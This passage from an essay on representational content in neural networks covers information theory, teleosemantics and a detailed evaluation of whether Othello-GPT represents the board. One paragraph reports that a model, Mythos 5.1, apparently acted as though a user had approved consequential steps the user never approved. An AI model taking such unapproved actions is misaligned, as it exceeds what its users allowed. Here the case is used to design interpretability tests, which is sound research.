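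This is a convincing reading of Shannon, and it shows that engineers rely on something much like representation. But they get the content of a signal from the code, which they know because they designed it. Mann himself says that neither communication theory nor teleosemantics constructs content out of correlations. In a trained network, nobody specified the code, so a researcher has to work out which parts act as sender and receiver, and what function they serve together, before the theorems apply. Mann also leaves open whether engineers' talk of "representing" is about content in the philosophers' sense.

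### Efficient codes

Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, suggests how to recognise a signal without being told what it was designed to do. Almost anything carries some information about its causes, but it is hard to build a system that transmits information efficiently. So if a system comes close to the theoretical optimum, it is probably *for* transmitting information. Martínez considers three quantities that an efficient system keeps low: the *rate*, or number of bits sent; the *distortion*, or how far the result falls short of what the task needs; and the complexity of the machinery that encodes and decodes. One group of neuroscientists has already reasoned this way. They found that certain cells in the eye compress information about the past very efficiently if the aim is to predict what comes next, and concluded that the cells represent the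 future.

For a source with two equally likely values, such as the verdict, let the distortion D be the share of cases in which the receiver ends up with the wrong value. The lowest rate that can achieve it is

$$R(D) = 1 - H(D), \qquad H(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

for D between 0 and 0.5. To make no errors, the receiver needs 1 bit per review. It needs no bits at all to be wrong half the time, because it can guess. The film-review model's units compare with this optimum as follows:

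| Unit | Compared with | Distortion D | Information carried (bits) | Lowest possible rate, R(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Verdict | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Q | Wording | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | Verdict | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| R | Exclamation mark | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is exactly optimal, and so is any unit that makes both kinds of error equally often about a property whose two values are equally likely. In a case this simple, we can't use efficiency to tell the unit that the model uses from the one it doesn't, or the verdict from the wording.

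This wouldn't trouble Martínez, who doesn't think such simple cases involve representation. *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* requires a *sweet spot*, a point on the rate-distortion curve after which extra bits suddenly become much less useful. The curve for a fair two-valued source is smooth and has no such point. By this standard, a unit that only tracks whether a single cue is present doesn't represent it.

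His positive example is modelled on vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators. In the model, two kinds of animal are each present half the time. Each kind has five properties. One is present exactly when the animal is, and each of the other four matches the animal's presence 95% of the time. A complete description of all ten properties takes 4.3 bits on average, but two bits are enough for a very good one. The sender uses one bit per kind to report whether most of its properties are present, and the receiver assumes that all or none are. The receiver then gets about 96% of the properties right, and further bits only help with the exceptions.

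This improves on choosing content by correlation because it explains why "leopard" is a better content for an alarm call than any one spot or shape. It also derives the natural kinds from the statistics instead of from a rule that restricts the candidates. Martínez points out that Skyrms's lists of changes in probability would contain 4,096 numbers for this example and still not reveal the sweet spot, because they ignore distortion.

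But somebody has to supply the measure of distortion. In the example, all ten properties count equally. If the monkeys needed to know about only one of them, the curve would be the smooth one for a coin toss and the sweet spot would disappear, even though the world had not changed. Martínez acknowledges in his later paper that researchers who can choose the measure freely can make any system come out as optimal. He thinks that natural selection or learning should determine the measure, and accepts that this makes his theory a version of teleosemantics. He may well be right in his earlier claim that Shannon's theory is the only theory of information we need, but we also need a theory of goals to choose the measure of distortion.

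### Correlations that keep a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to goals that a scientist assigns from outside, arguing that the resulting information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They also avoid relying on evolutionary history, because they want their theory to apply to any physical system, including a synthetic organism that never evolved. They therefore use continued existence, which they regard as the system's own goal.

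Their method is to scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system still lasts as long. If you swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, and if you move a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean, it will be about as strong an hour later. But if you move birds that have hidden food to forests where they hid none, more of them will starve, because they needed the information in their memories. The amount of *semantic information* is the smallest amount of correlation that lets the system last as long as it would with all its correlations intact. The content of a particular state is the set of probabilities it gives for the surroundings after you scramble all the correlations that make no difference to how long the system lasts.

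Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried this on a simulated forager. It moves at a constant speed, burns fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It heads towards food within range of its sensor and collects any food within a smaller radius. The researchers added errors to the direction the sensor reported and measured how long the forager lived, with 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

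The forager's expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then it fell steeply. The threshold follows from geometry. Suppose the forager can sense food 2 metres away and collect it within 1 metre. From 2 metres away, it can head up to 30 degrees to either side of the food and still pass close enough to collect it. That 60-degree range is a sixth of a full circle, so the sensor has to convey only log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, about the food's direction. A perfect sensor would convey infinitely many bits, nearly all of them useless. The threshold was the same for four different ways of searching. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have found similar thresholds in a model of a planet whose life regulates its climate and in networks of coupled oscillators.

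The method relies on interventions, so it can exclude correlations that make no difference, such as those of R. It is much less helpful for explaining error, because the content of a bird's memory is a set of probabilities, which a stolen nut doesn't make false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow information to be harmful, as in a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. But harm isn't the same as misrepresentation, since the bacterium may have registered the direction correctly and then done the wrong thing.

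The theory also fits language models badly. If we scrambled Q, the labels would be worthless, but the file containing the model's weights would last just as long. Over several years, scrambling Q might shorten the model's survival, because developers retire models that perform poorly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose the timescale and the boundaries of the system, although they discuss ways of choosing them objectively. For a language model, those choices could determine whether any of its states have content.

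### What training makes a language model's states for

Developers train a language model in stages, and Harding notes that the stages have different objectives. This makes it harder to say what the model's states are for. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later stages often include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the weights, can give a state a function.

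*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training and RLHF give a model different functions. Pre-training rewards a continuation for being probable, whatever it means. RLHF penalizes an answer for having an inappropriate meaning, for example for being false. So a model with only pre-training has the function of predicting text, while later training can give it tasks that involve getting things right about the world.

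Others see the later stages of training as more superficial. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they mainly control the output without significantly changing the internal states, and that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities with meaning before such training. The evidence on how much changes inside a model is mixed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined whether models encode who did what to whom in a sentence. Training a whole model on this task changed its deeper layers greatly, reducing their similarity to the original layers to between 0.25 and 0.49, where 1 means identical. But linear probes could already find some of the information before that training, scoring 10 to 26% out of a possible 100%. The paper takes this to confirm that the structure emerges in pre-training, but such low scores are weak support for that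 conclusion.

On a functional theory, however, a state can get new content without changing. Suppose Q first developed in pre-training because enthusiastic wording helps to predict phrases like "highly recommended". Q then helped by tracking which words were likely to come next, and it was in error when different words followed. Later, the developers trained the model to print verdicts, which connected the output to Q. Q still responds to the same reviews, but now it helps by tracking the verdict. A probe would give the same result before and after this training, so finding the information in a pre-trained model doesn't show that later training left the content unchanged.

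The same reasoning bears on whether a model's states are about the world or only about text. Yetman argues that language models have representations but stays neutral on this question. During pre-training, the fact that Paris is the capital of France helps a model only because people write that it is. If the text repeats a popular mistake, the model does better by repeating it too. Since Shea's theory requires a direct explanation of success, it seems to give a purely pre-trained model contents about text, at least where the text and the world differ. RLHF doesn't fully solve the problem, because people reward answers they believe are true, including mistakes they share. The case for contents about the world is stronger when success depends on the world itself, as when a program the model wrote has to run.

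Some researchers instead try to connect activations to the world through similarities between models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models trained on different data come to organise their activations in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that larger models agree more about which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such agreement can't show what the activations represent, because it doesn't distinguish a correct state from an error or an object from its correlates. They also cite later work which found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity, and that much of the reported agreement disappeared after controlling for this. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the models represented the world or what people write about it.

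Functional theories can make better sense of Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 represented an approval that the user never gave. Suppose training rewarded consequential steps only if the user had allowed them, and a particular internal state lets the model take those steps. The steps then succeed only when the user has actually approved them, so the state represents approval and is false when there is none. Harding's criterion suggests a test in which a researcher sets the state to "not approved", leaves everything else unchanged, and sees whether the model stops to ask. If it went ahead anyway, a mistake about permission would no longer explain what it did.

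### Swampman and functions that overlap

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of a living person. This Swampman talks and acts just as the person would, but he has no history of evolution or learning. On classical teleosemantic theories, none of his states mean anything, which many people find hard to believe. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but thinks Swampman acquires them as he learns from his successes and failures.

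Artificial networks could have the same problem. Someone could draw random weights that happened to match those of the film-review model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks, but Q would have no function in the random one and could never be wrong. Shea's reply doesn't help if the weights stay fixed, because the network then learns nothing from its mistakes. Perhaps Q would acquire a function once someone chose to use the network to label reviews. This coincidence is too unlikely to matter in practice, but if functional theories are right, nobody can establish what a state means by studying any network alone. A researcher also needs to know how the network was trained or what people use it for, and the developers of many downloadable models don't publish their training data.

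Even a complete history may not settle a state's content. Frogs snap at small dark spots because, for their ancestors, such spots were usually flies, and flies were good to eat. The frog's state could mean "small dark thing", "fly" or "food". We can rule out the first, because a frog gains nothing by swallowing a lead pellet, but the history doesn't separate the other two, because the flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also food. The film-review model is similarly ambiguous. Its output was compared with human labels during training, so Q's function could be to track favourable reviews or reviews that the labellers would call favourable. As Harding allows, there may be no fact about which it is. This is tolerable when the two nearly coincide, because almost all of Q's errors are then the same on either reading. It is more serious when a state is supposed to represent a user's approval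 but text that merely looked like approval earned the same reward during training.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more basic objection, that teleosemantic theories presuppose a system that already uses states for their content and so can't explain how such a system arises. Wu also holds that a real error has to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an observer notices. Nothing in the film-review model registers that it has mislabelled a review, so by this standard the 5% it gets wrong are errors only for us. The charge of circularity seems too strong, at least for this model, because we can say that training kept the connection from Q to the output because it made more labels correct, without assuming any representation. But Wu is right that the standard of correctness came from the developers. A model probably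 has to detect and correct its mistakes for them to count as errors by its own standard.

### Content as a gloss

It may be a mistake to look for a fact that fixes content. On the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary view, as Wu describes it, theorists attribute content to a system's states in order to explain the system, and the states don't have that content independently. We could fully describe the film-review model by saying that Q responds to certain wording, that the output copies Q, and that the label is right 95% of the time. Adding that Q means "favourable" connects this mechanism to the task that interests us. Someone interested in style could just as well say that Q means "enthusiastic wording", and neither of us would be wrong about the network.

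This view easily explains why functional theories keep needing someone to specify the task. It may also fit how scientists talk. Mann mentions a survey by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, which found that neuroscientists and psychologists don't use a thing's function to decide whether it is a representation. He replies that another researcher has disputed what follows from the survey, and that carefully studying how scientific explanations use representations may be a better guide than asking scientists. Yetman gives a reason to take content more seriously. We can explain how a squirrel reaches a bird feeder despite various obstacles by saying that it represents its goal and the layout of the garden. Without those contents, we would need a separate explanation in terms of nerves and muscles for every route.

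A deflationist can accept all of this as a reason for attributing contents, but must still grant that some attributions are clearly better than others. If we say that Q means that the review is favourable, we correctly expect that correcting Q will correct the label, but if we say the same of R, the matching expectation is false. Wu points out that deflationists still have to explain what makes a system suitable for this kind of interpretation. They will probably have to cite much the same facts about use, training and success as teleosemanticists do. The two sides would then disagree about whether Mythos 5.1 literally had a false belief-like state about the user's approval, but could agree on which experiment would make that description worth giving.

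## A claim judged step by step: does Othello-GPT represent the board?

Claims about what a model represents are easier to judge for a board game than for a user's approval, where nobody can list everything else the activation might be about. In a board game, the moves so far determine the exact position and which moves are legal, so researchers can check each step of a claim against known facts.

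Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an eight-by-eight board. The four centre squares start out full. The players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move is a token naming a square, such as "F4". The training data contain no board, no colours and no rules, and nothing in the model's design indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games drawn from a set of about 140,000. The move rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version,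 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. They claim that the model represents the state of the board and uses this representation to predict moves.

### What the probes found and what the edits changed

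Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the probes with a hidden layer did far better on the trained networks.

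*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry about such probes, that the probe rather than the model may have computed the board. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which counts against this. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because training might only have arranged the record of past moves so that the probe could work out the board from it.

The edits are better evidence. Li and colleagues took the model trained on random games and changed its activation at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.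 On another 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes' failure suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by colour. On the same model, linear probes were at best 75.0% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% accurate at classifying them as mine, theirs or empty.

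Mutual information can't explain this difference. Let R be the activation, C the colour label for a square and M the mine/theirs label. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other: on black's turn, "mine" means black, and on white's turn it means white. If the activation determines the turn, then

$$H(C|R) = H(C|R,\text{turn}) = H(M|R,\text{turn}) = H(M|R)$$

so the activation leaves exactly the same uncertainty about both labels. The mutual information could still differ slightly if one label were more uncertain than the other to begin with, but that would be a fact about the games and not about the model. If the injectivity theorem applies, the remaining uncertainty is zero for both labels in every layer, even without training, because the moves determine the board and the turn.

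Usable information does distinguish the labels. Suppose that an activation has one unit for whether the disc on a certain square is mine and another for whose turn it is:

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| mine | black | black |
| theirs | black | white |
| mine | white | white |
| theirs | white | black |

The colour depends on both units in the same way that a review's verdict depends on whether it says "good" or "bad" and whether "not" comes first. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear decoder can extract 1 bit about the owner and 0 bits about the colour, but a probe with one hidden layer can extract 1 bit about each. The measured accuracies are consistent with this. About 47% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time,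 close to the linear colour probe's 75%.

Interventions also support the labels "mine" and "theirs". On any single turn, changing a disc from mine to theirs is the same as changing its colour, so a successful edit of one position can't show which labels the model uses. But Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activation at every layer, whichever player was to move. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. The same direction therefore makes a disc count as black on black's turns and as white on white's turns, which is what "mine" means. Li and colleagues' edits also worked using a colour probe, but a probe with a hidden layer can push the activation one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's, so their success doesn't show that the model represents absolute colours.

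In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" are the more natural labels. The rules treat the two colours alike, so knowing which discs belong to the player about to move is enough to work out the legal moves, whatever that player's colour. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

### Ignoring the flips

Othello-GPT might represent only who placed a disc on each square, rather than the board itself. This record is correct for every empty square and every disc that still has its original colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately such a record could predict the board by training a predictor on whether anyone had played on a square, which player did and how long ago. The predictor did not work out which discs had flipped.

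This predictor was 80% accurate for black, white and empty. The linear colour probe did worse, at about 75% in Garg's replication, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. For mine, theirs and empty, the predictor was 81% accurate. The linear probe was 99% accurate, closing 92% of the gap between the predictor and a perfect score. The activation therefore contains the effect of the flips in a form a linear probe can read.

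Changing the rules of the game gives another kind of control. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of transformer on ordinary Othello and on three simpler variants, then compared three ways of editing the board. The first makes the smallest change that a linear probe needs to report the new board, the second follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, and the third replaces the activation with one predicted from the new board. Their scores run from −1, when the predicted moves still match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited one:

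| Rules | Linear probe's improvement over guessing | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board is decodable in every variant, but all three edits work only in ordinary Othello. In the last variant, edits can't change the decoded board. Every game there fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour follows from its square. A linear probe therefore decodes the board perfectly even from an untrained network, and the model doesn't need to record the colours.

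The third variant is more puzzling because its legal moves do depend on the discs' colours. Replacing the activation worked well (+0.86) only when Brodjian and colleagues fitted the replacement to a single point in the game. The model may store colours differently at different points, or use some other summary of the moves that a fixed edit can't reproduce.

In ordinary Othello, the edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth on. The network apparently forms its representation of the board in the middle layers, and the later layers then compute legal moves from board information they have already read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* similarly reports that the models it tested use linear information about the board only in certain layers and at certain game lengths, although even a model with one layer and one attention head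 has such information.

### Replications, new tasks and rules of thumb

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that the results support the original claim about Othello-GPT.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on pairs of games with different rules. Probes trained on one game's boards could edit the other game's boards almost as well as that game's own probes. In another pair, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two games were unrelated at first (similarity 0.03), but after one rotation per layer they almost coincided (0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions). So the structure doesn't depend on particular tokens. But scrambling the names preserves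 every regularity among the move sequences, so this result doesn't favour a board over a summary of those regularities.

The main evidence against a board representation comes from training models on new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained models on small samples of games labelled this way, and examined their predictions for other games. If a model learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should treat two games alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they don't. They scored each tendency from 0 to 1. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first, no better than one with random starting weights (0.708), and did worse on the second (0.624 against 0.843). In four other kinds of network, earlier training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the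 second.

They suspect that the models group boards by which moves are legal. When they trained models to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true boards. They say a model recovers "enough of" the board. Their test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so labelling pieces by colour or as mine/theirs doesn't affect it.

These results are compatible with the successful edits. The later layers can use the state of the squares to find legal moves even if the model learns other patterns when trained further on an arbitrary task. But the results count against the stronger claim that the model has a board representation it can use for any task about the position.

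Evidence that one version of Othello-GPT represents the board is not evidence that a version trained on different games does. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and others on a version trained on championship games. Unlike the version trained on random games, it can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid.

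*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the model computes the board by combining many independent rules of thumb about small parts of it. One rule, in the first two layers, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Later in the network, single neurons respond to particular lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such lines, and neurons in three layers recognise about 75% of them almost perfectly.

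Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted short logical rules to individual neurons. In one layer, the rules explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they switched off the neurons for one line of discs, the model's probability for a move fell about twice as much in positions where that line made the move legal as in positions where a different line did. They acknowledge that the partial effect suggests further mechanisms, and other researchers have found circuits for flips that don't fit such rules.

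Othello-GPT can use rules of thumb and still represent the board. The rules describe how the model works out and uses the state of each square, and an untidy calculation can produce an accurate state. In a comment on the interim report, a reader also doubted that a transformer could calculate the board much more neatly. A person updates the previous board after each move, but a transformer can't feed the finished board from one move into the same calculation for the next, so it has to work the board out again from partial results.

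The end of the game challenges the claim more directly. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got the legal moves right before the board, and more often towards the end. This held even when they counted only the squares needed to make the moves legal. A nearly full board may allow shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded. Editing the model's representation of the board still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 at this stage, so the model probably uses the board alongside something simpler.

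### A verdict at each step

The amount of information doesn't help us judge the claim here, because an untrained network probably carries complete information about the board too. The type of decoder that succeeds is much more informative. A weighted sum can't work out a long series of flips from a list of moves, so when a linear probe gets 99% of the squares right, the network must have done most of that computation. A linear probe is also a reasonable stand-in for the next layer, which begins by applying linear maps to the activation. At this step, the claim holds for "mine" and "theirs" but not for "black" and "white".

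Garg's comparison rules out one rival to the board, a record of who placed each disc. It doesn't rule out a coarser version of the board that omits whatever makes no difference to the legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues' results are some evidence for that version. Researchers could distinguish the full board from this coarser version by looking at squares whose owner can't affect any later move. If a model still represents who owns those squares late in the game, it represents more than prediction requires. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes' accuracy drops late in the game, as one would expect if the model stopped representing those squares, although they point out that those boards may simply be harder for the model to compute.

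There is strong evidence that the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games uses its representation of the board. Brodjian and colleagues' linear edit succeeds even though it changes only one layer, so the activation there has a large effect on its own. This addresses the concern that the edits work only because they change several layers at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that controlling the represented board may require changes in more than one place, because successive layers write parts of it and read from it.

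Researchers have in effect tested an algorithm that first finds the state of each square and then works out the legal moves from those states. The alignment map is linear, so it can't supply computation that the model lacks, as an unrestricted map could. However, the model's agreement with the algorithm covers only part of what a player does. The edits test only the next move, and Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite the history as well to make an edit last. The algorithm is also incomplete for the end of the game, when the model has other ways of finding legal moves. The evidence supports saying that the model computes legal moves from the states of the squares, but not that it keeps a board and updates it.

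Function comes from training, which rewarded the model for giving high probability to the moves that came next. In the random games, every legal move was equally likely, so the state of a square helped only by showing which moves were legal. In the championship games, players were trying to win, so the state of a square could also help predict which legal move they would choose. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured the effect on the model's top prediction. In the version trained on random games, the prediction depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal, while in the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. A direction could therefore have somewhat different functions in the two versions.

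A state's function determines what counts as an error. If a state leads later layers to treat B4 as the opponent's, the predicted moves are right only if B4 is the opponent's. The rule about A4 makes such errors because it can apply when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. The early layers then get the square wrong, and later layers usually correct it. This comes fairly close to meeting Wu's requirement that an error be a failure within the system's own organisation. However, according to the interim report, some of these rules act in parallel, so one doesn't necessarily correct another.

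Harding's test for misrepresentation is still missing, because the published edits mostly replace a true state with a false one instead of correcting a mistake the model makes by itself. Cao and colleagues provide mistakes that would suit the test. The total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. They can detect such violations in the activations but leave causal tests to future work.

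The hardest question is whether these states are about the board or only about regularities among move sequences. "B4 is mine" is true after certain sequences of moves and false after all others, so a description of those sequences could always replace it. No probe could distinguish the two descriptions on actual games, because they are true in exactly the same cases.

The best reason to think the model represents the board, rather than sequences of moves, is its behaviour on edited boards that no legal game could produce. A list of sequences doesn't specify which moves should follow on these boards, because no sequence leads to them, but the rules of Othello do, and the model's predictions matched the rules. However, the neurons that recognise legal moves respond to only a few squares at a time, and an impossible board can be made up of ordinary lines of discs. The result therefore supports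 the view that the model represents individual squares, which later layers combine, more than the view that it has a single representation of the whole board.

A program generated the 20 million random games, so "the board" here means the position that program calculated. If it had applied a rule wrongly, training would have rewarded the model for following the program rather than the official rules. The most defensible content to assign to a direction in the middle layers is that a certain square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move. Li and colleagues' claim is largely right about individual squares, at least where they affect which moves are legal, but the evidence doesn't show that the model represents the board as a whole.
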